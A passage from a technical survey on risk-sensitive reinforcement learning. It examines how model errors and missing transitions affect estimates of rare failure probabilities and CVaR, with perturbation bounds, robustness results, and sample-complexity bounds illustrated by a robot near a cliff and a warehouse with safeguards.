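Birrell and colleagues apply their method to 124 recorded failure times of lithium-ion batteries, very few of which lie in the tails. Simple bounds on H assume that the true density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the model's. The researchers reject this assumption for the batteries because it excludes any true distribution whose tail falls off more slowly than the fitted one. The analyst instead specifies how much heavier the true tail might be and calculates the worst case among the distributions that this allows. This gives a proper stress test, but the result depends on a judgement about the tail that can't be made from 124 failure times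 alone.

### Small errors that multiply

Structure can make a failure probability sensitive even if no single probability in the model is tiny. Take a warehouse that burns down only if four independent safeguards all fail, each with probability 0.1. The fire then has probability 0.1^4 = 0.0001. If a model puts each failure rate at 0.05, it puts the fire at 0.00000625. A factor of 2 at each safeguard has become a factor of 16. (The same multiplication makes it attractive to test the safeguards separately.)

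The model can also get the probability of the fire wrong when every failure rate in it is correct. Suppose that a power cut, with probability 0.001, disables all four safeguards at once, and that each safeguard's failure rate of 0.1 already includes this possibility. The true probability of the fire is then about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 predicted by a model that treats the safeguards as independent.

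Long sequences of ordinary events behave in the same way. Imagine a robot that starts 10 steps from the edge of a cliff. Each step takes it one step closer with probability q, which is less than half, or one step further away with probability 1 − q. Let x be the chance that it ever gets one step closer than it is now. It either does so immediately or first moves away and then has to come back two steps, so x = q + (1 − q)x². The relevant solution is x = q/(1 − q). To reach the edge the robot has to do this 10 times, which gives a probability of

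(q/(1 − q))^10.

The failure probability is 0.00021 at q = 0.30 and 0.00084 at q = 0.33, so an error of 0.03 in the probability of a common transition changes the failure probability by a factor of four.

The score of a trajectory is the sum of the scores of its steps. With q at 0.30, the walks that reach the edge take 17.5 steps towards it and 7.5 steps away on average. Each step towards the edge scores 1/0.3 and each step away scores −1/0.7, so the sensitivity index is 17.5/0.3 − 7.5/0.7 = 47.6. The positive and negative scores roughly cancel in a typical walk. They don't cancel in a failing walk because it has unusually many steps towards the edge, and the model gives each of those steps a slightly wrong probability.

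Recorded data cover these steps well. In a log of 200 steps, about 60 go towards the edge, and the standard error of q is 0.032, so an error of 0.03 is typical. Even with 10,000 recorded steps, the standard error of 0.0046 leaves the failure probability uncertain by more than 20%. Large tail errors can therefore come from common transitions as well as rare ones.

The courier from earlier is also more exposed to model error than it seemed. Suppose the day's lateness is the sum of 100 independent delays, each with a mean and a standard deviation of 1 minute in the model. The total is then roughly normal with mean 100 minutes and standard deviation 10. If the true mean of each delay is 6 seconds longer, the mean total rises by 10 minutes, a whole standard deviation. CVaR at alpha 0.01 rises only modestly, from about 127 to 137 minutes, but the probability of exceeding 137.2 minutes rises 33-fold,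 from 0.0001 to 0.0033. A model learned from data with good coverage can therefore estimate CVaR well and still estimate a very small failure probability poorly.

### When the error stays in proportion

Under some conditions, a small model error causes only a moderate relative error in the failure probability. Wagner and colleagues prove such a result for physical systems that fail when a calculated quantity, such as groundwater flow, crosses a limit. The inputs are uncertain and normally distributed, and a computer solves the equations approximately on a grid. The result uses an estimate from the first order reliability method (FORM), which finds the failure point closest to the average inputs and replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat one through that point. The error in the failure probability is at most a constant times the grid error times the FORM estimate. If the boundary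 is flat, FORM is exact, so the relative error is at most a constant times the grid error.

In the load example, an error of at most 0.01 in every predicted load would change the failure probability by about 4%. But the theorem requires the failure region to be convex and the model's error to stay below a fixed bound for all inputs. A standard deviation that is 10% too small violates the second condition, since the error grows with the load. A learned model may well violate it too, if its predictions get worse farther from its training data.

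The simplest guarantee for transition models comes from multiplying errors along a trajectory. Suppose every transition probability in the model is within a factor of 1 + r of the true one. A trajectory of at most H steps then has a probability within a factor of (1 + r)^H of the true one. The failure probability is a sum over such trajectories, so it is within the same factor. With r = 0.01 and H = 100, the factor is 2.7. The actual error is often smaller. For example, if the model overstates the robot's chance of a fall by 10%, each failing trip contains only one transition with a 10% error, and the probabilities of the safe moves before it are almost exactly right.

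If trips can go on forever, (1 + r)^H has no limit, but mathematicians have found bounds that depend on the number of states instead. The earliest of these is O'Cinneide's theorem of 1993, which Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, state as follows. Take two Markov chains with the same L states in which every state can be reached from every other. (A Markov chain is what remains of an MDP once the policy is fixed.) The two chains must have zeros in the same places. If corresponding transition probabilities between different states differ by at most a factor of ρ, the stationary probabilities, meaning the long-run fractions of time spent in each state, differ by at most a factor of

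ρ^L.

Thiede and colleagues call this surprising because the bound needs no other information about the chain. With three states and errors of up to 10%, every long-run fraction is within a factor of 1.33 of its true value, even for states the chain rarely visits.

Failure probabilities need a slightly different argument. Suppose a robot stuck on ice slips with probability a in each minute, gets rescued with probability b, and otherwise waits. It slips before being rescued with probability a/(a + b). If the model has both a and b within a factor of 1 + r, the numerator and denominator are each within that factor, so the result is within a factor of (1 + r)². Freidlin and Wentzell found a formula of this kind for any finite Markov chain. The probability of leaving a set of states through a particular exit is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums of products, and each product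 contains one transition probability for each state in the set. Nothing is subtracted, so relative errors can't grow through cancellation.

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, uses this formula to compare two models that have the same support. The results cover games between two players, with MDPs and Markov chains as special cases. If |S| is the number of states, the difference between the two values, which can be failure probabilities, is at most

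(1 + r)^(2|S|) − 1.

This bound is additive, so it allows large relative errors when the probabilities are tiny. The proof for Markov chains gives a more useful bound on the ratio of the two values, which lies between (1 + r)^(−2|S|) and (1 + r)^(2|S|).

This bound applies to the robot near the cliff if the walk also ends when the robot is 20 steps from the edge, which hardly changes its failure probability. The walk then has 21 states. Between q = 0.30 and q = 0.33, the largest ratio of transition probabilities is 1.1, so the failure probabilities differ by at most a factor of 1.1^42, or about 55. They actually differ by a factor of 4. To guarantee a factor of 2 with this bound, the engineers would need to know every transition probability to within 1.7%.

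Additive errors in the transition probabilities are harder to use. If no positive transition probability in either model is below η, an additive error of d changes a transition probability by a factor of at most 1 + d/η. Chatterjee takes η from only one of the models, which isn't enough if the other contains a smaller positive probability. For the robot on its 100-move trip, η is at most 0.0001, so even an additive error of 0.0001 allows the chance of a fall to double.

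Chatterjee's work extends a result that Solan published in 2003. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) describes it as concerning a sequence of finite two-player games whose transition probabilities converge to those of a target game. If none of these games contains a transition that the target game lacks, their long-run values converge to the target's value. The bound with the exponent 2|S| adds a measure of how accurate a model has to be, which can't be determined from convergence alone.

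### A missing transition

All of these ratio bounds fail if the model omits a transition, because the ratio is then infinite. Chatterjee gives an example of two chains with the same two states. The first chain stays in the first state forever. The second chain moves to the second state with probability ε at each step and never returns, so it eventually reaches that state with probability 1, however small ε is. Similarly, a robot that walks forever with a 1 in a billion chance of falling per move will eventually fall with probability 1, but a model without falls gives a probability of 0. Limiting the number of moves makes the additive error small again, but the relative error is still 100%.

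Chatterjee argues that assuming the correct support is often realistic, since engineers typically know which variables can change in a given state and only have to estimate the probabilities. This is plausible for a designed system such as a communication protocol or a circuit, but less so for transition tables that come from counts, as in the robot model without falls. Later work on verification makes a similar assumption. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) covers models where the environment may choose its transition probabilities from a given set. Part of its continuity proof relies on a "Constant-Support" condition, which prevents the environment from changing the sets of states in which the system can remain forever.

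Engineers can easily fix the support by giving every conceivable transition a small positive probability. With a log of 1,000 safe moves, one common method adds an imaginary fall and an imaginary safe move to the counts, so the estimated chance of a fall is 1 in 1,002. That estimate is still ten times too high, and it depends mostly on the imaginary counts rather than on the robot's behavior. Neural networks that output a normal distribution also give every next state a positive density, but the density of a fall may be too low by a factor of thousands or billions. The theorems still apply to such a model, but their bounds are useless because a useful bound requires both the right support and a small ratio for every transition.

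How much damage a missing transition does depends on the alternatives to it. Thiede and colleagues extend O'Cinneide's theorem to chains with different supports, as long as both chains contain a common set of transitions that still connects all the states. They measure the sensitivity of the stationary distribution to a transition from state i to state j by

1 / (the probability that the chain, starting from i, reaches j before it returns to i).

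This is an upper bound on how fast the logarithm of any stationary probability changes with the probability of that transition, and at least one of these logarithms changes at least half that fast. Suppose the direct transition has probability 0.0001, but the chain also gets from i to j by other routes with probability 0.1. The sensitivity is then about 10, and removing the direct transition changes the stationary probabilities by only about 0.1%. If the direct transition is the only way to j, removing it makes j unreachable. This is the case for the robot's fall, because the robot has no other way to end up on the ground.

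Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, show that even large relative errors can be harmless in states that the chain seldom visits. In their example, a chain spends half its time in state 1 and leaves it for state 3 only with a small probability. The perturbed chain has an extra transition out of state 3 that the original lacks. O'Cinneide's bound is infinite here, yet the stationary probabilities barely change. Their theorem requires accurate probabilities only for transitions that are frequent compared with the flow out of the most isolated part of the chain. (The constants are large. With three states, a relative error of β in those transitions guarantees stationary probabilities only to within 486β.)

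If someone puts the robot back at the start after each trip, the fallen state is the most isolated part of the chain. This theorem therefore counts the transitions into it and the return to the start as frequent, and requires their probabilities to be accurate. Only the probabilities of events much rarer than falls can be badly wrong, such as the chance that someone puts a fallen robot back at the wrong position. This tolerance disappears if a fall can lead to something rarer and worse, such as a fallen robot occasionally rolling into a canal. The canal is then the most isolated state, and the model has to be accurate about the moves of a robot that is already on the ground.

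## Does optimising CVaR already protect against model error?

Minimising CVaR in a learned model partly protects the true mean loss against model error, but not the true CVaR, which such errors can still change greatly. Chow and colleagues recommend minimising CVaR partly for this protection. They point out that the CVaR in one model equals the mean loss in the worst of many altered models. An agent that keeps CVaR low in its learned model therefore also keeps the mean loss low in every altered model, and the true environment may be one of them. The protection fails when the learned model omits a transition.

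### CVaR as a worst-case mean

Suppose an imagined opponent may multiply the model's probability of each trajectory by a weight ξ. The weights must lie between 0 and 1/alpha, and the new probabilities must still sum to one, so E[ξ] = 1. The dual form of CVaR is

CVaR = the maximum over ξ of E[ξ · L].

The threshold formula shows that CVaR is the largest mean loss that reweighting trajectories can produce when the weights ξ lie between 0 and 1/alpha and average one. Since the weights average one, E[ξL] = w + E[ξ(L − w)] for any threshold w. Since no weight exceeds 1/alpha, this is at most w + E[(L − w)+]/alpha, which equals CVaR at the w that minimises it. The reweighted mean therefore can't exceed CVaR. It equals CVaR when trajectories with losses above the VaR get weight 1/alpha, those with losses below it get 0, and those exactly at the VaR get whatever brings the average weight to one.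 The reweighted mean is then the average loss over the worst fraction alpha.

At alpha 0.02, the robot's trips with a fall get a weight of 50, which raises their share from 0.995% to 49.75%. Safe trips get a weight of about 0.51. The CVaR of 0.4975 is therefore the ordinary mean loss of a robot that falls on almost half of its trips.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of transition probabilities, so its weight can be split into one multiplier per step. Chow and colleagues treat 1/alpha as an error budget. The opponent may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the multipliers along any trajectory must not exceed 1/alpha. In the robot example, the opponent in the worst case multiplies the chance of a fall by 50 on the first move and by about 98 on the last. The last multiplier can exceed 50 because the multipliers on the 99 safe moves before it have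 a product of 0.51.

For the equality with CVaR to hold in general, the multipliers must be allowed to depend on the whole trip so far. Chow and colleagues write them as depending only on the step, the current state and the next state. In the courier example, the worst case makes another red light more likely when the courier is already late, and the courier's position alone doesn't show the delay so far.

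*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) gives a related result in which the opponent gets a new budget at every step and can increase each transition probability by a factor of up to 1/alpha, regardless of what happened earlier. The policy that minimizes the worst-case mean loss is then the one that minimizes iterated CVaR. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust MDPs, Bäuerle and Glauner extended such equivalences in 2022 to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR at different tail levels.

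Chow and colleagues also tested whether a low-CVaR policy tolerates a faulty model. A simulated vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.05, and a collision costs as much as 40 moves and ends the mission. They planned one policy to minimize the mean cost and another to minimize CVaR at alpha 0.11. They then moved each obstacle to a neighboring cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times on the altered maps. The mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy 5 times. The average cost of a successful run was 18.1 for the mean-cost policy and 18.9 for the CVaR policy.

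This is good evidence that a cautious policy can cope with a slightly wrong map, but the error budget doesn't fully explain why. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, entering that cell becomes a collision. That collision has probability 0 on the original map, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. The second policy probably kept its distance from obstacles because of the random moves, and that distance also helped when an obstacle was one cell out of place. It would have helped much less against an obstacle in a part of the map that looked empty.

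### The disputed algorithm

Chow and colleagues found their policies by planning backwards from the end of the trip, with the current tail level added to the state. A transition with multiplier ξ changes the level from y to y · ξ. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can choose the wrong policy, however finely it divides the levels.

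In the counterexample, the agent receives a reward of 10 with probability 0.5 and has no decision to make. Otherwise, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At alpha 0.5, the average reward over the worst half of outcomes is 0 with the certain option and −14 with the gamble. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4 because it effectively lets the agent choose an action after the opponent has set the weights. A real agent has to commit to a policy first.

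This error can make a policy look safer than it is. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that the value the algorithm computes for a policy is never worse than the policy's actual CVaR, and can be better. They also showed that in some problems, no single policy based on the running level is optimal for every initial level. In their example, initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same running level of 0.5, but each requires a different action. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

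The dual form itself is not in dispute. Hau and colleagues prove that the step-by-step decomposition is exact for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the weights. They also note that methods tracking the accumulated reward, such as the running budget described earlier, are unaffected. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for trips without a fixed end, and gives the agent a learning signal at every step instead of only at the end. The vehicle test also stands, since it counted failures in simulation rather than relying on the algorithm's own estimates.

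### One budget for two purposes

Suppose the robot's model puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 100,000 per move, a tenth of the true value. The model's failure probability is then 0.0009995 per trip, and its CVaR at alpha 0.01 is about 0.10. This CVaR is well above the true mean loss of 0.00995, so the protection holds for the mean, but it is only a tenth of the true CVaR of 0.995.

At alpha 0.01, the budget lets the opponent multiply probabilities by up to 100. Correcting the model uses a factor of 10, which leaves only a factor of 10 for concentrating on bad luck, while the true CVaR requires the full 100. The next table compares several models at the same alpha.

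| Model's chance of a fall per move | Model's CVaR | Covers the true mean (0.00995)? | Covers the true CVaR (0.995)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (correct) | 0.995 | yes | yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.100 | yes | no |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0100 | barely | no |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0010 | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | no | no |

In the last row, a smaller alpha doesn't help because the model assigns probability 0 to a trip with a fall, and multiplying 0 by any weight gives 0. Godbout and Durand note that the weights affect only events that already have a positive probability.

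Other risk measures that work by reweighting have the same limitation. One example is the exponential measure (1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)], where a larger γ means more caution. Osogami uses the fact that this measure equals the maximum, over altered distributions, of the mean loss minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence from the model divided by γ. (The paper prints the divergence multiplied by γ.) The divergence is infinite for any distribution that adds a new outcome, so this measure is also 0 for the robot whose model has no falls, for every γ. The earlier bound with an additive error epsilon does cover a missing fall, but only because someone supplies epsilon and the maximum loss M.

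### A margin for understated probabilities

If the model contains every relevant trajectory but understates some of them, a smaller tail level can make up for it. Suppose no trajectory's true probability is more than c times its probability in the model. The dual form for the true CVaR at alpha allows the opponent to give each trajectory at most 1/alpha times its true probability. This is at most c/alpha times its probability in the model. Every altered distribution that counts towards the true CVaR at alpha therefore also counts towards the model's CVaR at alpha/c, and so

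true CVaR at alpha ≤ model's CVaR at alpha/c.

With alpha = 1, this is the original protection for the mean, in which the true mean loss is at most the model's CVaR at 1/c. For the robot with the tenfold error, c is 10. The model's CVaR at 0.001 is 0.0009995/0.001 = 0.9995, just above the true CVaR at 0.01, which is 0.995. An engineer who wants to limit the CVaR at 0.01 should compute it at 0.001 in this model. That takes about ten times as many rollouts, because only one rollout in a thousand belongs to the tail.

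The bound can be much too high if the model's largest relative errors are on harmless trajectories. Suppose the model gives the correct probability of a fall but gives a safe detour a tenth of its true probability. Then c is still 10, and at alpha 0.05 the bound is 1, although the true CVaR is 0.199.

Comparing losses instead of trajectories avoids this problem. The same bound holds if, for every z, the true probability of a loss above z is at most c times the model's. The expected excess E[(L − w)+] is the integral of this probability over z from w upwards, so it is also at most c times the model's, and the bound follows from the threshold formula. In the detour example, this condition holds with c = 1, and the bound is exact.

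Finding c is difficult because it depends on the true probabilities. Engineers who can bound the relative error of every transition can use the earlier bound for whole trajectories. If the error is at most 1% per transition, c is at most about 2.7 over 100 transitions, and a true tail level of 0.01 requires a level of 0.0037 in the model. At 10% per transition, c could be as large as 13,800, and the required level is below 1 in a million. At that level, the model's CVaR is usually close to the worst loss the model contains, which gives little information about the policy.

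The bound on c also has to hold for the policy the agent will use, since an agent that chooses its policy inside the model may favor routes whose dangers the model understates. If the model omits the fall, no finite c is large enough. If engineers know independently that the robot falls on at most 1 in 10,000 moves, they can put that figure into the model. The margin is more useful when they trust an overall factor but don't know which probabilities are wrong.

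### Risk over models instead of outcomes

Another approach applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model itself. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) start with a prior distribution over possible models and update it with data to get a posterior distribution. At every step, they compute the mean outcome under each model and take the CVaR of these means over the posterior. The result is an average over the models that look worst for the agent, but within each model it is a plain average over good and bad luck.

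Suppose the robot's log contains 1,000 safe moves and no fall. Wang and Zhou's prior in effect adds one imaginary fall and one imaginary safe move to the counts, so the average chance of a fall under the posterior is again 1 in 1,002. Across the worst 5% of models, that chance averages about 0.004, which gives a pessimistic mean loss of 0.33 per trip. This estimate is very cautious, since the true mean loss is 0.00995, whereas CVaR over outcomes in the model built from raw counts is 0.

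With a long log, the comparison is reversed:

| Log | CVaR over models, worst 5% | CVaR over outcomes, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 moves, no fall | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 million moves, 1,000 falls | 0.0106 | 0.199 |

With 1,000 recorded falls, the posterior is narrow and the pessimistic mean is close to the true mean. The robot still falls on about 1% of its trips, but a measure of risk over models no longer gives these falls any extra weight. Wang and Zhou prove that the added pessimism shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions. They consider this an advantage, because the agent becomes less cautious as its knowledge improves. That suits a designer who cares about the mean loss and worries only about having too little data, but limiting the worst 5% of trips requires caution that remains even when the model is perfect.

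The pessimism also doesn't guarantee that the estimate is on the safe side. In Wang and Zhou's large-sample formula, averaging over the worst 5% of models shifts the estimate for a single step by about 2.06 standard errors, but in about 2% of logs the sampling error in the optimistic direction is larger than that. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so it applies only to logs with many falls.

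Computing the CVaR over outcomes in each model and then averaging these values over the worst models combines the two kinds of caution. For the long log this gives about 0.21, slightly above the true CVaR of 0.199. For the short log it gives 1, the largest possible loss, which is safe but uninformative. Optimizing a combined measure is harder than evaluating it. Hau and colleagues point out that Rigter and colleagues extended the disputed algorithm to Bayesian MDPs in 2021 without a proof, so that method has no guarantee of optimality either.

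The Bayesian calculation gives a nonzero risk of falling, even though the log contains no falls, only because someone listed a fall as a possible next state and the prior gave it some weight. If the prior had included a hundredth of an imaginary fall instead of a whole one, the average chance of a fall under the posterior would be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. If nobody had listed a fall as a possible next state, every model in the posterior, including the worst 5%, would give it probability 0.

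## How much data does it take to learn the transitions that cause rare failures?

Even when a model lists a fall as a possible next state, the probability of that fall has to be estimated from data. The accuracy of the estimate depends much more on the number of recorded failures than on the number of recorded moves. Estimating the probability of a failure to within about 10% takes about 100 recorded failures, which for the robot means recording about a million moves.

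### Counting falls

If the engineers record 5,000 moves, or about 50 trips, the log will contain 0.5 falls on average. The model estimated from its counts therefore depends on whether a fall happened to occur.

| Falls in the log | Probability of such a log | Estimated chance of a fall per move | Model's CVaR at alpha 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.99 |
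| 2 or more | 0.09 | 4 in 10,000 or more | 1 |

The true CVaR is 0.4975, and no log of this length gives a value near it. The estimated chance of a fall is correct on average over many logs, but in any single log it is either 0 or at least twice the true value. The estimated CVaR averages only 0.39, because it can't exceed 1 and so the logs with several falls don't make up for those with none. A similar bias affects any CVaR computed directly from a sample of losses, because the threshold formula uses the w that minimizes the expression for that sample, and on average this minimum is no higher than the true CVaR.

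Longer logs help slowly. If each of n moves has a chance p of a fall, the number of falls has mean np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative standard error of the estimate is

1/√(np).

For a relative error of 10%, the log must contain 100 falls, which takes a million moves, or about 10,000 trips. The CVaR at 0.02 then has the same relative error and usually lies between 0.45 and 0.55. For a relative error of 1%, the engineers would need 100 million moves.

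A learned model can need far less data if a failure is a combination of several common events. In the warehouse example, each of the four safeguards fails on one night in ten. Estimating the probability of a fire to within 10% by waiting for fires would take about a million nights. Testing each safeguard 3,600 times gives the same precision if they fail independently. Each would fail about 360 times, which is enough to estimate its failure rate to within 5%, and four independent errors of 5% combine to about 10%. But separate tests can't reveal shared causes of failure, such as the power cut. This approach doesn't reduce the data needed for the robot, because a single rare transition causes the whole loss.

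### What a log without failures can rule out

Even a log with no failures gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. If each move fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n moves is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. If the true probability were higher than 3/n, a log with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three.

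After 5,000 safe moves, the bound is 6 in 10,000, six times the true value. That allows a failure probability of up to 5.8% per trip, so the CVaR at 0.02 could be anything up to 1. Counting the same data as 50 safe trips also gives 5.8%. To lower the bound to the true chance of 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need 30,000 moves without a fall, but only about one in 20 logs of that length would have no falls.

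The rule applies to an event specified before anyone looks at the log. It doesn't apply to "anything the log doesn't contain", which by definition occurs zero times in every log. If every move led to a state that never came up again, the next move would almost certainly lead to a new state too, however long the log.

The total probability of all outcomes missing from a sample is its missing mass. The usual estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. An observation is new to the rest of the sample exactly when its outcome occurs only once, so the fraction of such observations indicates how often the next one will be new. Suppose a log of 5,000 moves contains 50 different mishaps, each recorded once, and every other outcome occurs many times. The Good-Turing estimate is 50/5,000, so about 1% of future moves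 will lead to outcomes that aren't in the log. The counted model gives all of these missing outcomes a probability of 0.

The Good-Turing estimate works well when there are many rare outcomes, but not when there is only one. If the robot's log contains no fall, the estimate is 0, although the missing mass is 1 in 10,000. If the log contains exactly one fall, the estimate is 2 in 10,000, although the missing mass is 0. The method is still unbiased here, because the estimate and the missing mass both average about 0.6 in 10,000 over all logs of 5,000 moves.

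The missing mass is the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator of it achieves a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Their proof starts with outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each one after the first into a small part with a quarter of its probability and a large part with the rest. Two such distributions can differ in which part of a pair is the small one. With a small probability that doesn't vanish as the sample grows, both produce the same sample, which lacks one part of that pair and all later pairs. The missing masses are then in the ratio 7 to 5, but an estimator that uses only the sample must give the same answer for both.

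The theorem guarantees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a relative error above 1 in 10,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian say that they didn't try to improve these numbers. The result therefore rules out a universal method without showing how badly a reasonable one does in practice. Methods that assume something about the distribution can still work. Good-Turing achieves a small relative error for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare outcomes share the missing mass. For some light-tailed distributions, knowing the mathematical form of the tail is enough.

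Mossel and Ohannessian prove a similar result for the chance of a new record, meaning that the next loss exceeds every loss so far. No estimator can learn this chance to within a small relative error for all distributions, but the rule of three still gives an upper limit. If losses have a continuous distribution, there is a level that a new loss exceeds with probability q. The chance of a new record is above q only if all n recorded losses fall below that level, which happens with probability (1 − q)^n. So in 95% of logs, the chance of a new record is below about 3/n. After 5,000 days, the courier can be fairly sure that fewer than 6 days in 10,000 will set a new record for lateness, but can't use the log to set a similar limit on how late those days will be.

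### Confidence bounds for CVaR

Engineers can also estimate CVaR without a transition model, from the total losses of n independent trips. (The same bounds apply to rollouts in a simulator, but there they cover only sampling error.) The simplest confidence bound uses a one-sided version of the band that Budde and colleagues place around the distribution of outcomes. With 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding any given loss is at most

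e = √(ln 20 / (2n))

above the fraction of recorded trips that exceed it. Using e as epsilon in the earlier sharp bound on CVaR gives the upper bound that Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive.

If the error e is at least alpha, the bound is the maximum loss M. At an alpha of 0.01, e drops below alpha only after about 15,000 trips, or 1.5 million moves for the robot.

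The bound also needs a value for M. It depends on the largest possible loss but not on the smallest. Thomas and Learned-Miller originally wrote that it doesn't depend on the largest, an error Thomas (2020) corrects in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

A bound that Brown published in 2007 needs fewer trips when alpha is small. In the form that Pariente and Indelman give, for losses between 0 and M and an error chance of δ, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most

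M · √(5 ln(3/δ) / (alpha · n)).

The table below shows how many trips it takes before each 95% upper bound can fall below the maximum loss. The figures for Brown's bound assume the most favorable case, an estimated CVaR of 0.

| Tail level alpha | Bound from the uniform error e | Brown's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 410 |
| 0.02 | 3,700 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 million | 20,000 |

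The number of trips needed grows with 1/alpha² in the column based on the uniform error and with 1/alpha in the other. The uniform error allows for a mistake of about 1/√n at every point of the distribution, and the threshold formula divides that mistake by alpha. But recorded frequencies have smaller absolute errors in the tail than in the middle, and the standard error of a fraction near 1% is about a fifth of that of a fraction near 50%.

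The sharper result uses the fact that, if the threshold w is the VaR, at most a fraction alpha of trips have a loss above it. The excess loss (L − w)+ is therefore 0 on nearly all trips, and its variance is at most alpha · M². Its average over n trips has a standard error of at most M · √(alpha/n). Dividing by alpha gives M/√(alpha · n), where alpha · n is the number of trips in the tail. Keeping the same precision requires the same number of tail trips, so n must grow in proportion to 1/alpha.

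Brown's proof assumes that losses have a continuous distribution, and the robot's losses don't have one. This matters little, because adding a tiny random amount to every loss makes the distribution continuous and hardly changes its CVaR. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that also shrinks as 1/√(alpha · n) and covers any bounded loss, continuous or not.

Suppose the engineers record 15,000 trips and the robot falls on 149 of them. The estimated CVaR at 0.02 is 0.497. Thomas and Learned-Miller's 95% upper bound is 0.996 and Brown's is 0.758. An ordinary confidence limit for a proportion gives a tighter bound of 0.57 because it assumes, correctly, that every loss is either 0 or 1. Much of the apparent need for data comes from using bounds that allow for loss distributions the robot can't have.

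Thomas and Learned-Miller found that their upper bound was tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, which is compatible with the robot's figures. At 95% confidence, their bound is always tighter when alpha is above about 0.07, because Brown's has a larger constant. Brown's bound is tighter only at more extreme tail levels.

### From estimating CVaR to choosing a policy

The bounds so far apply to one fixed policy. An agent searching for a good policy must compare many, and researchers have studied how the amount of data it needs depends on the tail level. In the next table, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is how far the chosen policy's CVaR may fall short of the best policy's. The table omits constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

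| Problem | Enough data for any problem of this kind | Data that the hardest known problems require |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, one decision per trip | A/(alpha · d²) | A/(alpha · d²) |
| Static CVaR, several decisions per trip | SA/(alpha² · d²) | SA/(alpha · d²) |
| Iterated CVaR, with free choice of states to sample | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ · alpha² · d²) | (1 − γ · alpha) · SA/((1 − γ)⁴ · alpha · d²) |

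The rows for static CVaR count trips and come from Wang and colleagues' bounds on regret over K trips. With several decisions, the upper bound grows as √(SAK)/alpha and the lower bound as √(SAK/alpha). Setting each bound divided by K equal to d, the average shortfall per trip during learning, and solving for K gives the figures in the table.

No method can avoid the factor 1/alpha, as a simple example shows. Suppose one action fails with probability alpha, so its CVaR is 1, and another fails with probability alpha · (1 − d), so its CVaR is 1 − d. After n trials of each, the expected numbers of failures differ by n · alpha · d, while the actual counts each vary randomly by about √(n · alpha). The difference exceeds this variation only if n is at least about 1/(alpha · d²). With alpha at 0.01 and d at 0.1, that is about 10,000 trials of each action.

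When there are several decisions per trip, the upper bound has an extra factor of 1/alpha, which means 100 times as much data when alpha is 0.01. Wang and colleagues remove this factor by assuming that every policy's total loss has a continuous distribution whose density never falls below some positive number. Their algorithm keeps a running budget that should start at the VaR. Under this assumption, the algorithm locates the VaR accurately, and the variance of the excess loss is then about alpha. Without the assumption, their proof can only use the fact that this variance is at most 1.

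The VaR can be impossible to find when losses jump. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1. The median payoff is 0 under the usual definition, but half of the time the sample median is 1, however large the sample. CVaR doesn't have this difficulty, because a wrong threshold near such a jump may hardly change it. So the extra factor could come from the proof rather than from the problem itself. Wang and colleagues left this question open in 2023. The robot is one of the unsettled cases, since its loss is either 0 or 1.

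The row for iterated CVaR comes from Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*. They assume a generative model, which lets the agent sample the next state from any state and action, so the samples are single transitions rather than whole trips. Trips never end, but a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter.

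The upper and lower bounds again differ by a factor of about 1/alpha. They agree for a fixed alpha as the horizon grows, and also when alpha is at least γ. In the second case, the requirement falls to SA/((1 − γ)³ · d²), so a mildly cautious agent needs no more data than one that optimizes only the mean, up to constants and logarithms. When alpha is small, meaning the agent is very cautious, the data requirement is known only to within a large factor.

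Neither bound contains the factor 1/alpha^(H−1) in Du and colleagues' results, because a generative model lets the agent sample rarely visited states directly without having to reach them.

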